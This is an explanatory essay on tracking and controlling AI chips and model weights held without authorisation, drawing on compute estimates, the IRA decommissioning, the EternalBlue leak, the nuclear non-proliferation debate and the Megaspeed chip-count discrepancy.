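# Controlling AI chips and model weights held outside authorised hands

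## What the stocks are and who may hold them

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, depend on two stocks, the specialised chips that do the computing and the weights, which are the files of learned numbers that make up the models. Governments restrict who may buy the chips, and many leading developers keep the weights of their best models private. Some chips and weights still end up with people or bodies that the relevant authority has not approved. Smugglers bring chips into countries under export controls, an employee can copy a file, and a government that loses power may keep the machines it ran. Controlling these holdings means counting them, finding them, limiting their use or disabling them, and then judging how reliable the result is.

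### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the simple arithmetic that large AI models require, with huge numbers of calculations running in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known line, which includes the H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and China's Huawei (Ascend) also design their own chips. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose open datasets supply much of the public information on AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of these chips apart from Huawei's.

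Developers train a frontier model on a cluster, which is a group of many thousands of chips connected in a data centre to work on a single job. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of these machines and the number of operations performed with them. A FLOP is one operation, either a multiplication or an addition, and developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

Because chips differ so much in power, a count of units means little. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

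H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The peak figure is for "dense" arithmetic, which excludes any speed a chip gains by skipping multiplications by zero. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit rating. The unit compares chips' rated specifications, but their performance in real work also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch has since built an index that takes these factors into account. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100e is still the common unit, and it is good enough for rough estimates of who has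 how much compute.

The other stock is the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the very long calculation that makes up a model. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, the cluster computes a guess at what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. The chips multiply the user's input by them to produce the answer piece by piece.

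Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, but running one can take far fewer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A trained model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a drive from any electronics shop. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold that file, and two standard servers of eight chips each could run the model for a modest number of users. Serving the public takes far more compute. OpenAI, with around a billion users, used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

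Running a frontier model thus takes both stocks, but lacking chips and lacking weights have different consequences. Someone who has the weights may need only a dozen or so chips to run the model, and can rent them. Someone with many chips but no weights can train a model from scratch or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A holder of smuggled chips can therefore download a fairly recent model to run on them.

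### Owning a chip, housing it and using it

Ownership, possession and use of an AI chip are usually split between different parties, whereas with ordinary consumer goods one person usually has all three. Ownership is legal title. Possession means having the chip on one's premises, where one can unplug it, move it or turn an inspector away. Use means running jobs on it, which a customer can do over a network from another continent.

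Oracle, an American cloud company, installs its own chips in leased data centres and rents out the computing, with OpenAI among its largest customers. A landlord owns the building, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI runs the jobs. The user can also change when nothing else does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 xAI, a developer that SpaceX had already taken over, had agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal transferred no title and moved no chips, so an authority's register of only owners and addresses would not have shown the new user.

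Legal ownership can be unclear. Some of the largest data centres belong jointly to a technology company, a property developer and outside investors, and others serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI therefore assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. When an AI developer rents compute from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts it as the cloud company's.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

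The developers themselves own surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates what five of them were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, H100e (median) | 90% interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
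| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how they divide their fleets between frontier models, cloud customers and products such as ad selection. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, probably less than half of the computing power running worldwide at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so the same machines stay in its fleet for years.

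The "Other" category in Epoch AI's ownership data is the most difficult part for anyone trying to find unauthorised stocks. Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting the compute it can assign to named owners from the total that chip designers have sold. Hyperscalers hold 71% of the world's AI compute, China 5% and xAI about 3%, which leaves roughly a fifth, or some four million H100e. Most of it probably has ordinary owners. The largest group is likely to be the "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the biggest, and there are dozens more. The others are national projects that governments support but companies mostly own, firms that want their own machines, and public laboratories. But nobody has published a full breakdown, and a buyer who wanted to avoid attention would be harder to notice in this category than in any other.

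Any error in the rest of the table also carries over into the remainder, and errors occur even in an open project with careful staff. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. This had inflated "Other", and therefore the world total, by around a million H100e, which is 5% of the total and more than Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. Epoch had published the 71% figure one day before it announced the correction. If that figure used the uncorrected total, the hyperscalers' share was nearer 75% and the remainder nearer a sixth.

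These figures differ from a count of installed machines for two further reasons. First, chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation then takes weeks or months. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Millions of H100e were therefore in transit, in warehouses or partly installed for legitimate reasons. Second, the stock has grown a good deal since the period covered by the 2025 shares. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e, a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

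Epoch tracks where chips are located in a separate database built on customs records. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 10% isn't comparable with the 5% for Chinese owners, because it counts the chips in a country regardless of who owns them.

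Developers can also permit other companies to hold their model weights, so even a closed model may be stored in several companies' data centres. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers on machines over which OpenAI has no operational control, and those machines have to load the weights to answer a request.

### Authorised by whom

An authorised holder is a person or body that a named authority permits to hold given chips or weights. Naming the authority is the most important part of this definition because authorities disagree about who should be permitted.

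A front company might buy an advanced Nvidia chip in South East Asia, ship it to China without an American licence, and sell it to a dealer in Shenzhen, who resells it. The shipper would have broken US export law, and the US government would not accept the final buyer as a permitted holder. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, however, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That statistical report mentions the point only in passing, and the claim covers only sales, so an importer who hid the chips from Chinese customs might still have broken Chinese law. The claim is consistent with research by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Using Chinese government records and other data, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026,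 for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. Universities that buy equipment this way do not appear to be hiding from the Chinese authorities.

China can also restrict chips that the United States allows Chinese companies to buy. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules for the Chinese market. The United States required a licence for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports, so that autumn a Chinese company that wanted H20s faced more risk from its own government than from the American one.

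Permission also depends on the date and on the individual item. Smugglers took Nvidia's H200 into China in 2024, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the same model there lawfully. A rack in Shanghai could then hold two physically identical H200s, only one of which was exported under a licence. The American rules also distinguish possession from use, so Chinese customers may generally rent chips located abroad, subject to some conditions, even where they may not import them.

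The developer usually decides who may hold model weights, relying on contracts and trade secrecy, although a state may add its own rules. A developer that publishes its weights in effect authorises everyone who accepts the licence terms, and only a state could then call a holder unauthorised. A claim that someone holds chips or weights without authorisation is incomplete unless it names the authority and the date.

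### Five ways out of authorised hands

Chips and model weights end up outside authorised hands by different routes, and the route determines what record an investigator can start from. The same chip may take more than one route.

A stock may *never have been registered*. Its holder may have bought it openly, and becomes unauthorised only by ignoring a new duty to declare it. Much AI compute could go undeclared in this way. The unofficial public catalogue in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so a new registry could not simply copy the rest from a published list.

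A *diverted* stock goes first to a permitted buyer or place and then to one that is not permitted. US prosecutors allege, for example, that employees of the server maker Supermicro steered $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was sending them on to China. The seller has invoices, which may be accurate, but they cover only the sale to the pass-through company.

A stock is *stolen* if someone took the chips or weights without the rightful holder's consent, as when an engineer copies a weights file to a private drive before leaving for another job. The developer may never notice the copying because the original file stays where it was, whereas a stolen server leaves an empty space in the rack.

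Stocks that were *lawfully released and later forbidden* are the best documented and often the hardest to recover. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s (about 220,000 H100-equivalents) before the US began requiring export licences for them in April 2025. The requirement stopped further shipments but did not recover the chips already delivered.

Finally, a stock is *orphaned* when the authority over it changes but the holder and the machines do not. If two rival cabinets each claim to be the lawful government, a minister from each may demand the stock held by a state computing centre. Even if the centre's staff have a perfect inventory, whether they are authorised holders depends on which cabinet one recognises.

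## Why handing in weapons differs from handing over digital stocks

Suppose the staff of that state computing centre recognise one of the two cabinets and hand over whatever its minister asks for. Once lorries have taken the chips away, the centre has none left. The minister also receives a drive containing the model weights, but the centre may have kept a copy. People expect a surrender to disarm whoever surrenders because they are thinking of weapons, for which this is mostly true. That expectation rests on four assumptions, not all of which hold for digital files.

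### Four premises about surrender

1. Removal: once the giver has handed an item over, the giver no longer has it.
2. Counting: an outsider can count the items.
3. Witnessing: an outsider can watch their destruction and be sure that they will not work again.
4. Replacement: the giver can replace them only slowly, or only in ways that other people would notice.

If all four conditions hold, the giver is weaker by a known amount for some time. Removing the weapons weakens the giver, and counting them shows by how much. Witnessing guards against the recipient secretly selling them on. How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly the giver can replace the weapons. An army that hands in ten thousand rifles and buys ten thousand more the next day is as well armed as before.

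The premises concern only what the giver hands over. They support the conclusion that those items are gone, but they could all be true even if the giver had a second store elsewhere. Showing that a declaration is complete requires separate evidence, for weapons as much as for files.

| Holding | Removal | Counting | Witnessing | Replacement slow or conspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for thousands, no for a few |
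| Nuclear warheads | Yes | Yes, given access | Yes, though secrecy may limit what a witness sees | Yes, above all for the nuclear material |
| AI chips | Yes, though the giver may rent others | Yes | Yes | Yes for tens of thousands, no for a dozen |
| Model weights | No | Only the copies that the holder shows | Only for a particular copy | Yes for retraining, but a holder who kept a copy has nothing to replace |
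| Know-how | No | No | No | Nothing to replace, because people remember it |

Chips are much like arms in that a crushed H100 is as useless as a crushed rifle. They are in some ways easier to count, because a handful of companies design nearly all of them and keep sales records. Their main weakness under the removal test is that a company can give up every chip it owns and rent a cluster abroad the same week. A company free of export controls can also replace its chips by ordering more, while one under controls needs a smuggler. The $2.5 billion scheme that US prosecutors allege at Supermicro suggests that large quantities can be smuggled for some time before anyone brings charges.

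Weights fail the removal test, and this failure undermines counting and witnessing too. A group's firepower grows roughly in line with its rifles, at least until every fighter has one, so a group that has *n* rifles and gives up *k* of them keeps the firepower of *n* − *k*. With weights, let *C* stand for what a holder can do with the model on the chips available. One copy of the file is enough for *C*, and a hundred copies add nothing except insurance against loss:

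capability = *C* if the holder has one copy or more, and 0 if the holder has none

Handing over 99 copies out of 100 therefore leaves the holder as capable as before. A count of copies is informative only if it is zero, and the number can rise again an hour later without a factory or a delivery. A witness can watch a technician shred a drive, and that drive really is gone, but the event disarms the holder only if the drive held the last copy. Nobody can see that by looking at the drive. (Proving that a single machine no longer stores a model is a difficult problem in its own right.)

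Suppose searchers find 95% of what they look for. A group with 1,000 rifles keeps 50, a twentieth of its firepower. If a holder has ten copies of a file, and searchers have an independent 95% chance of finding each, they have about a 60% chance of finding all ten (0.95 to the tenth power). In the other 40% of cases, the holder keeps at least one copy and therefore the whole capability.

The replacement test is less clear-cut for weights. A holder who hands over the weights and erases every other copy is disarmed for a time, because they would have to train the model again or make do with a slightly older open-weight one. But an outsider cannot tell this holder from one who kept a copy on a drive at home.

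### What the IRA's disarmament proved

The Provisional IRA, the largest republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, put its weapons out of use in four stages. CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, part of Ulster University's archive on the conflict, dates these stages from October 2001 to September 2005. The British and Irish governments had agreed to create the commission (IICD) in 1997, and it was independent of both. Its members in 2005 were the Canadian general John de Chastelain, the Finnish brigadier Tauno Nieminen and the American diplomat Andrew Sens.

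The last stage was by far the largest. In CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain says that he and Nieminen handled every weapon to identify, count or weigh it. The arms included heavy machine guns, surface-to-air missiles and flame throwers. Two clergymen, a Methodist and a Catholic, also watched. The IRA refused to allow photographs, and the law governing the process barred the commissioners from recording serial numbers. The IRA described the process as putting arms "beyond use", not as "surrender". In law, "beyond use" meant making the arms permanently inaccessible or unusable, and the IRA did not have to give them to an opponent.

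The items that the commissioners saw were thus properly removed, counted and witnessed, but this did not establish that they had seen everything. Their report of 26 September, which The Irish Times reprinted in full as *IICD report*, compared their inventory with estimates of the IRA's holdings that they had received in 2004. The security forces on both sides of the border had produced and agreed on these estimates. The commissioners found their inventory "consistent with these estimates" and believed that they had seen the whole arsenal.

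Consistency was a fairly weak test, because the estimates were ranges. De Chastelain would not disclose them, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the security forces estimated that the IRA had between 800 and 1,200 rifles, and the commissioners counted 1,000. The count is within the range, but if the true total was 1,200, the IRA still had 200. If the commissioners had counted 700, they would have known that at least 100 were missing, provided the range was right. In general, a holder whose true stock is between a low estimate *L* and a high estimate *U*, and who hands over *I* items, may have kept as many as *U* − *I*. The comparison can expose a large shortfall, but it cannot rule out a modest reserve.

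The ranges were wide because much of the stock was twenty years old. Members had fired some rounds in training, splinter groups had taken some weapons with them, and a man who had hidden a cache might have died without telling anyone where it was. De Chastelain doubted that the paramilitaries themselves knew exactly what they had in every place. Outsiders had no exact figures either. BBC News' *IRA Guns* (2005) explained that the estimates in the press came from Jane's Intelligence Review, which had drawn on security estimates. Nuclear inspectors also compare records with what they find, but they start from measured quantities of material, which the IICD did not have.

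The commissioners had other evidence. When they asked the IRA's representative whether this was everything, he said yes, which he had not said after the previous stage in 2003. They had also heard second-hand from the security forces that IRA members were scouring the country for weapons.

 

The ammunition was the most persuasive detail. Most of it was still in the manufacturers' sealed boxes, but a good deal arrived loose, in belts or as single rounds of many sizes, as though people had emptied old hiding places. An organisation giving up only a central store would have had little reason to include these. The loose rounds were evidence of a wide search, but they could not show that every local unit had taken part. De Chastelain conceded that the commission had "no way of knowing for certain" that the IRA had kept nothing.

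Doubts surfaced within months. In January 2006 the commissioners reported (*Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, reprinted by The Irish Times) that security sources in Northern Ireland had intelligence that some individuals and groups had kept a range of arms, including handguns. The Irish police told the commissioners that their own reliable sources had produced no such intelligence. The two forces had agreed on the size of the arsenal but disagreed about what was left of it, and the commissioners kept to their finding because they had no evidence against it. The Independent Monitoring Commission, a separate body that assessed paramilitary activity, had received reports that the retained material went beyond a few personal handguns or lost caches. Later in 2006, in an answer to the MP Philip Dunne, the Northern Ireland Secretary, Peter Hain, quoted that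 commission's view that local units would have held back any such weapons against their leaders' orders.

Nine years later, *Paramilitary Groups in Northern Ireland* (2015), by the Police Service of Northern Ireland and MI5, concluded less tentatively that the Provisional IRA still had access to some weapons, and that a few members were storing them to keep them from dissident republicans. It also judged that none of the groups on ceasefire could rebuild the capability they had at their peak. The incomplete surrender still largely disarmed the IRA, because a group that keeps a small share of its rifles keeps only a small share of its firepower.

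It is harder to say how much the loss of the weapons contributed to the peace. The IRA leadership had chosen politics, and might have left its weapons buried even if it had kept them all. De Chastelain thought that a shipment on the old scale would take "a hell of a long time" to arrange, but he also pointed out that the IRA had relied mainly on home-made explosives in the previous decade, and that anyone could buy fertiliser and sugar. The premise that surrendered weapons are hard to replace therefore held for missiles but not for home-made bombs.

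The public had to take much of this on trust. De Chastelain said in 2005 that the inventory would eventually become available. In 2011 Paterson, then Northern Ireland Secretary, told Parliament in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* that the commission had not given the inventory even to the two governments. The commissioners feared the details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed, and arranged for the US State Department to hold the records. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the comparison behind the finding.

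A commission overseeing the surrender of model weights would have even less evidence to work with. It could confirm that a file was the right one and watch the drive being destroyed, but it would have no security estimate of how many copies existed. It would also have nothing comparable to the loose ammunition, because a file retrieved from fifty hiding places is identical to one that never left the building.

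### Hacking tools that nobody could take back

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of a stock of its hacking tools in 2016. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them that August, and in April 2017 it released a batch that included EternalBlue. EternalBlue was an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and the NSA had built it for its own use (Fortune, 2017).

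On 12 May 2017 criminals or state hackers launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted the files it found and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It infected about 300,000 machines. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit. The NSA still had its own copy throughout, and so did everyone who had downloaded the release. If the Shadow Brokers had returned every file in late April, nobody would have lost the ability to use the exploit.

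Arresting a suspect did not stop the Shadow Brokers either. They went on posting while Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, was in custody. Martin later pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information, but it remains unclear whether the group's material came from him. Even after seizing one person's copies, the authorities could not be sure that nobody else had any.

In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the exploit to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys how serious the loss was, but unlike a missile, which can be fired only once, the exploit could spread to any number of people and be used repeatedly.

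The remedy was to patch the vulnerable computers. Microsoft had released an update that closed the flaw on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Each computer that installed the update became immune to the exploit, whoever held the code. The NSA's copy therefore lost value along with the criminals' copies, but only gradually, because many computers still lacked the update two months after its release. Owners of old systems such as Windows XP got a patch only after the attack had begun, according to Central Florida Public Media (2017).

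Only part of this remedy carries over to model weights. If someone uses a stolen model to find flaws in software, defenders can patch those flaws, and may find them first with a model of their own. But a capable model, unlike an exploit, does not depend on a particular flaw and can look for new ones. For uses such as writing code or planning an operation, there may be nothing to patch. Weights are also much larger than an exploit. A one-terabyte file takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, so a developer's security staff have some chance of noticing the theft, but none of noticing the copies the thief makes afterwards.

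### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for restricting a dangerous technology, and several heads of AI companies have suggested an equivalent for AI of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) develop the comparison in most detail in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences naming the chips and their recipients, officers would inspect data centres, and chips declared obsolete would go through verified decommissioning so that nobody could secretly resell them.

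Hendrycks and colleagues treat weights differently, comparing them to weapon designs and protocols for making bioweapons, which governments protect through secrecy and staff vetting. They aim to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, but do not expect companies to keep weights from the most capable states. They regard dangerous weights, once public, as "irreversibly proliferated". Their scheme therefore relies on preventing release and includes no way to recall a model, which is consistent with weights failing the removal test.

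The case for concentrating on chips rests partly on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence that compute matters for building models, but it has little bearing on someone who runs a model that another party trained.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the non-proliferation model on three grounds. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry. It has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers already get around chip controls and other countries may learn to make their own chips. AI's strategic value is also a matter of degree, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

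Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that a civil nuclear programme can do without bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing, so an inspector who finds either has reason for alarm. No such line separates peaceful from harmful AI. An inspector who finds a thousand chips in a data centre still has to establish who is using them, for what, and with whose permission.

Chip controls can limit how many chips reach unauthorised hands even though, as the critics rightly say, some get through. Chips are expensive, only a few factories make them, and each smuggled chip has to be physically transported. The critics also accept that export controls can gain time, which is a good part of what Hendrycks and colleagues want from them. The critics' argument is stronger against controls on weights. If an open-weight model a few months old is good enough for most purposes, guarding the best closed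 model gains only those few months.

Missing a few items in an inspection matters less for chips than for nuclear warheads, because the value of a stock of chips depends on its size. An inspector who overlooks ten chips in a hundred thousand has missed very little, whereas even one overlooked warhead is a nuclear weapon. Model weights are closer to warheads in this respect, because a single overlooked copy contains the whole model.

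The critics instead recommend standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Such bodies suit companies that want to operate openly and lawfully, but they offer little help with a holder who hides a stock and doesn't want to meet a standard.

In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu instead propose shifting the focus of control from hardware to weights. They score a model's risk by its computational scale, the sensitivity of its data and its autonomy, and propose audits using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Such an audit might show that a model complies with a rule while keeping its weights secret. But it covers only the model that a state chooses to present, so it would not detect a second, undeclared one.

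### Bomb designs, and weights without chips

A defender of the nuclear comparison can object that information survives every disarmament. A state that dismantles its warheads still has physicists who know how to build them, and the IRA's bomb-makers still knew how to make bombs after the group gave up its weapons in 2005. If disarmament can succeed while that knowledge remains, a surviving weights file may matter less than the removal test suggests.

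The objection is right about know-how, and it shows that a sharp contrast between weapons and information is too simple. Someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes specialised plant and years of work to produce. The closest equivalent in AI is knowledge of how to train a frontier model, which is also of limited use without a large computing cluster. Weights are the finished product of that training. They are as easy to copy as a design but far closer to being usable, so comparing them with designs understates the problem.

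Another objection is that weights do nothing without chips. Klyman and Piliero stress that large language models, like nuclear explosions, require finite physical inputs. A weights file stored on a drive is indeed inert, so an authority that could deny its holder all chips would not need to find the drive.

Controlling chips is a difficult way to stop someone from running a model, because so few are needed. Two servers containing sixteen H100s in total can run a trillion-weight model, and that is less than a millionth of all the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Unlike plutonium, AI chips can also be rented by the hour from many businesses. If an authority seizes the holder's chips but misses the drive that stores the weights, the holder can run the model again after getting access to two other servers.

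Controlling chips does limit how widely the holder can use the model. If each running instance needs sixteen H100s, ten thousand instances would need 160,000 chips, more than half the capacity of Colossus 1. A holder would struggle to buy, house and power that many chips without anyone noticing.

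## Counting chips: what a discrepancy shows

Anyone looking for a hidden stock of chips first has to know how many chips there should be. Nuclear inspectors use a method called material accounting, in which they compare what a site should hold, according to its records, with what they find there. The calculation is simple, but the result is easy to misread.

### How inspectors balance nuclear material

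The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of every movement of uranium or plutonium and measures the whole stock at intervals, usually once a year. Inspectors check the ledger and repeat some of the measurements. For each period between two stocktakes they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant itself produces, and shipments include measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If the staff measure 109.4 kg, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for.

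That 0.6 kg is not yet evidence of theft, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. If the errors in all four terms combine to a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, chance alone produces a gap of 0.6 kg or more about one time in nine. Inspectors therefore set an alarm threshold. If it is 1.65 standard deviations, here about 0.8 kg, a plant with no theft sets off a false alarm in 5% of periods. With that threshold, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a theft of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 1.65 kg.

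Large plants are harder to check because the error grows with the amount they handle. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. Someone could take 100 kg, enough for about a dozen bombs, and still have a fair chance of going undetected in the annual balance. Inspectors partly make up for this by calculating the balance more often and using cameras and seals.

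### The same sum for chips

For a company that owns AI chips, the equation becomes:

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + purchases − resales − failed and scrapped chips − chips counted on site

For the whole world, production takes the place of purchases, and the sum has to allow for chips that have left the factory but that nobody has installed yet:

unaccounted-for chips = production − chips in transit or storage − failed and scrapped chips − chips located

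Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to the pipes it is processed in. Errors in counting chips come from the records. A customs form may list servers where an invoice lists chips. A standard server holds eight chips and one of Nvidia's large racks holds 72, so a clerk who enters a rack as a server undercounts by 64 chips.

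| Term | Who has the figures | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Production | TSMC and the chip designers | A fair estimate, from revenue and supplies of components |
| First sale | Chip designers | A fair total, but little about individual customers |
| Later sales | Distributors, server makers, cloud companies | Little |
| Transit and storage | Each holder | A rough range |
| Failures and scrapping | Operators and recyclers | Almost nothing |
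| Chips on site | Whoever runs the site | Only what the holder shows |

Chips are especially hard to track after their first sale. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains, so its invoices often do not show who ended up with a chip. Epoch AI does not explicitly model smuggled chips in its ownership data, but its world total includes them as sales to some buyer, most plausibly in the "Other" category.

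A dishonest holder can use chip failures to explain missing chips. If 3% of chips fail for good each year (an invented rate), a company with 100,000 chips can write off 3,000 a year without arousing suspicion, and some of those could be working chips that it has sold. An authority can guard against this by asking to see the dead chips and checking their serial numbers.

A global balance is too imprecise to reveal smuggling. The installation delay alone leaves roughly four million H100e uncertain, about six times the best estimate of all the compute ever smuggled into China. A useful balance has to cover a single company or site, where an inspector can compare invoices with machines.

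### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

The best-known discrepancy in chip counts involves Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, became Nvidia's largest customer in South East Asia within three years, and rented chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, among others. US rules allowed such rentals, but some of the chips themselves are suspected to have gone to China.

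Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and that November. The hardware contained at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000, according to the passages that Epoch AI quotes. The balance is then:

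0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

The opening stock is zero because the company was new. Resales and failures are entered as zero only because nobody has published figures. At the average price that the import data imply, about $34,000 per GPU, the missing chips would be worth $1.7 billion.

Failures cannot explain most of the gap, since more than a third of the chips would have had to break within three years. Timing could explain more. If Nvidia's staff counted before the last imports arrived, or left out crated hardware, the chips they missed would be part of the 50,000-chip gap. If 20,000 chips were waiting for installation and 4,000 had failed, the gap would shrink to 26,000. The import figure may also contain errors. It combines customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, so a server that entered one country and then moved to the other could appear twice unless analysts matched the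 records.

In another count of imports, a sister company in Malaysia alone bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. The two totals differ but don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. Neither source gives a complete record.

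Nvidia disputed that any chips were missing. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports a statement from the company that it had inspected the data centres several times and found all the chips on site. The statement could be true even if the gap is real, if the inspectors checked only the chips on Nvidia's own list. Such a list may have been shorter than the customs record, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia.

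### What investigators found at the sites

Three governments in the region have looked for the hardware or asked where it went. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no GPUs. This account comes from one anonymous official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official also said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

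The empty racks are evidence that the chips were not at that site, but not good evidence of where they went. The private jet can't account for much of the gap. A server with eight GPUs weighs about 140 kg, so 50,000 GPUs in complete servers would weigh nearly 900 tonnes, and an ordinary business jet would need hundreds of flights to move them.

Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its main data centres, has import records but not a full record of what left. It began requiring permits to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips only in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still trying to establish whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that hardware linked to Megaspeed had left the country. Because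 there is so little documentation from before July 2025, one would expect a lack of evidence whether or not the chips had left.

Singapore had faced the same difficulty in a separate case. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that after Dell and Supermicro servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, the minister K. Shanmugam said his government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Each government can see goods cross its own border, but has to ask the next one what happened to them afterwards.

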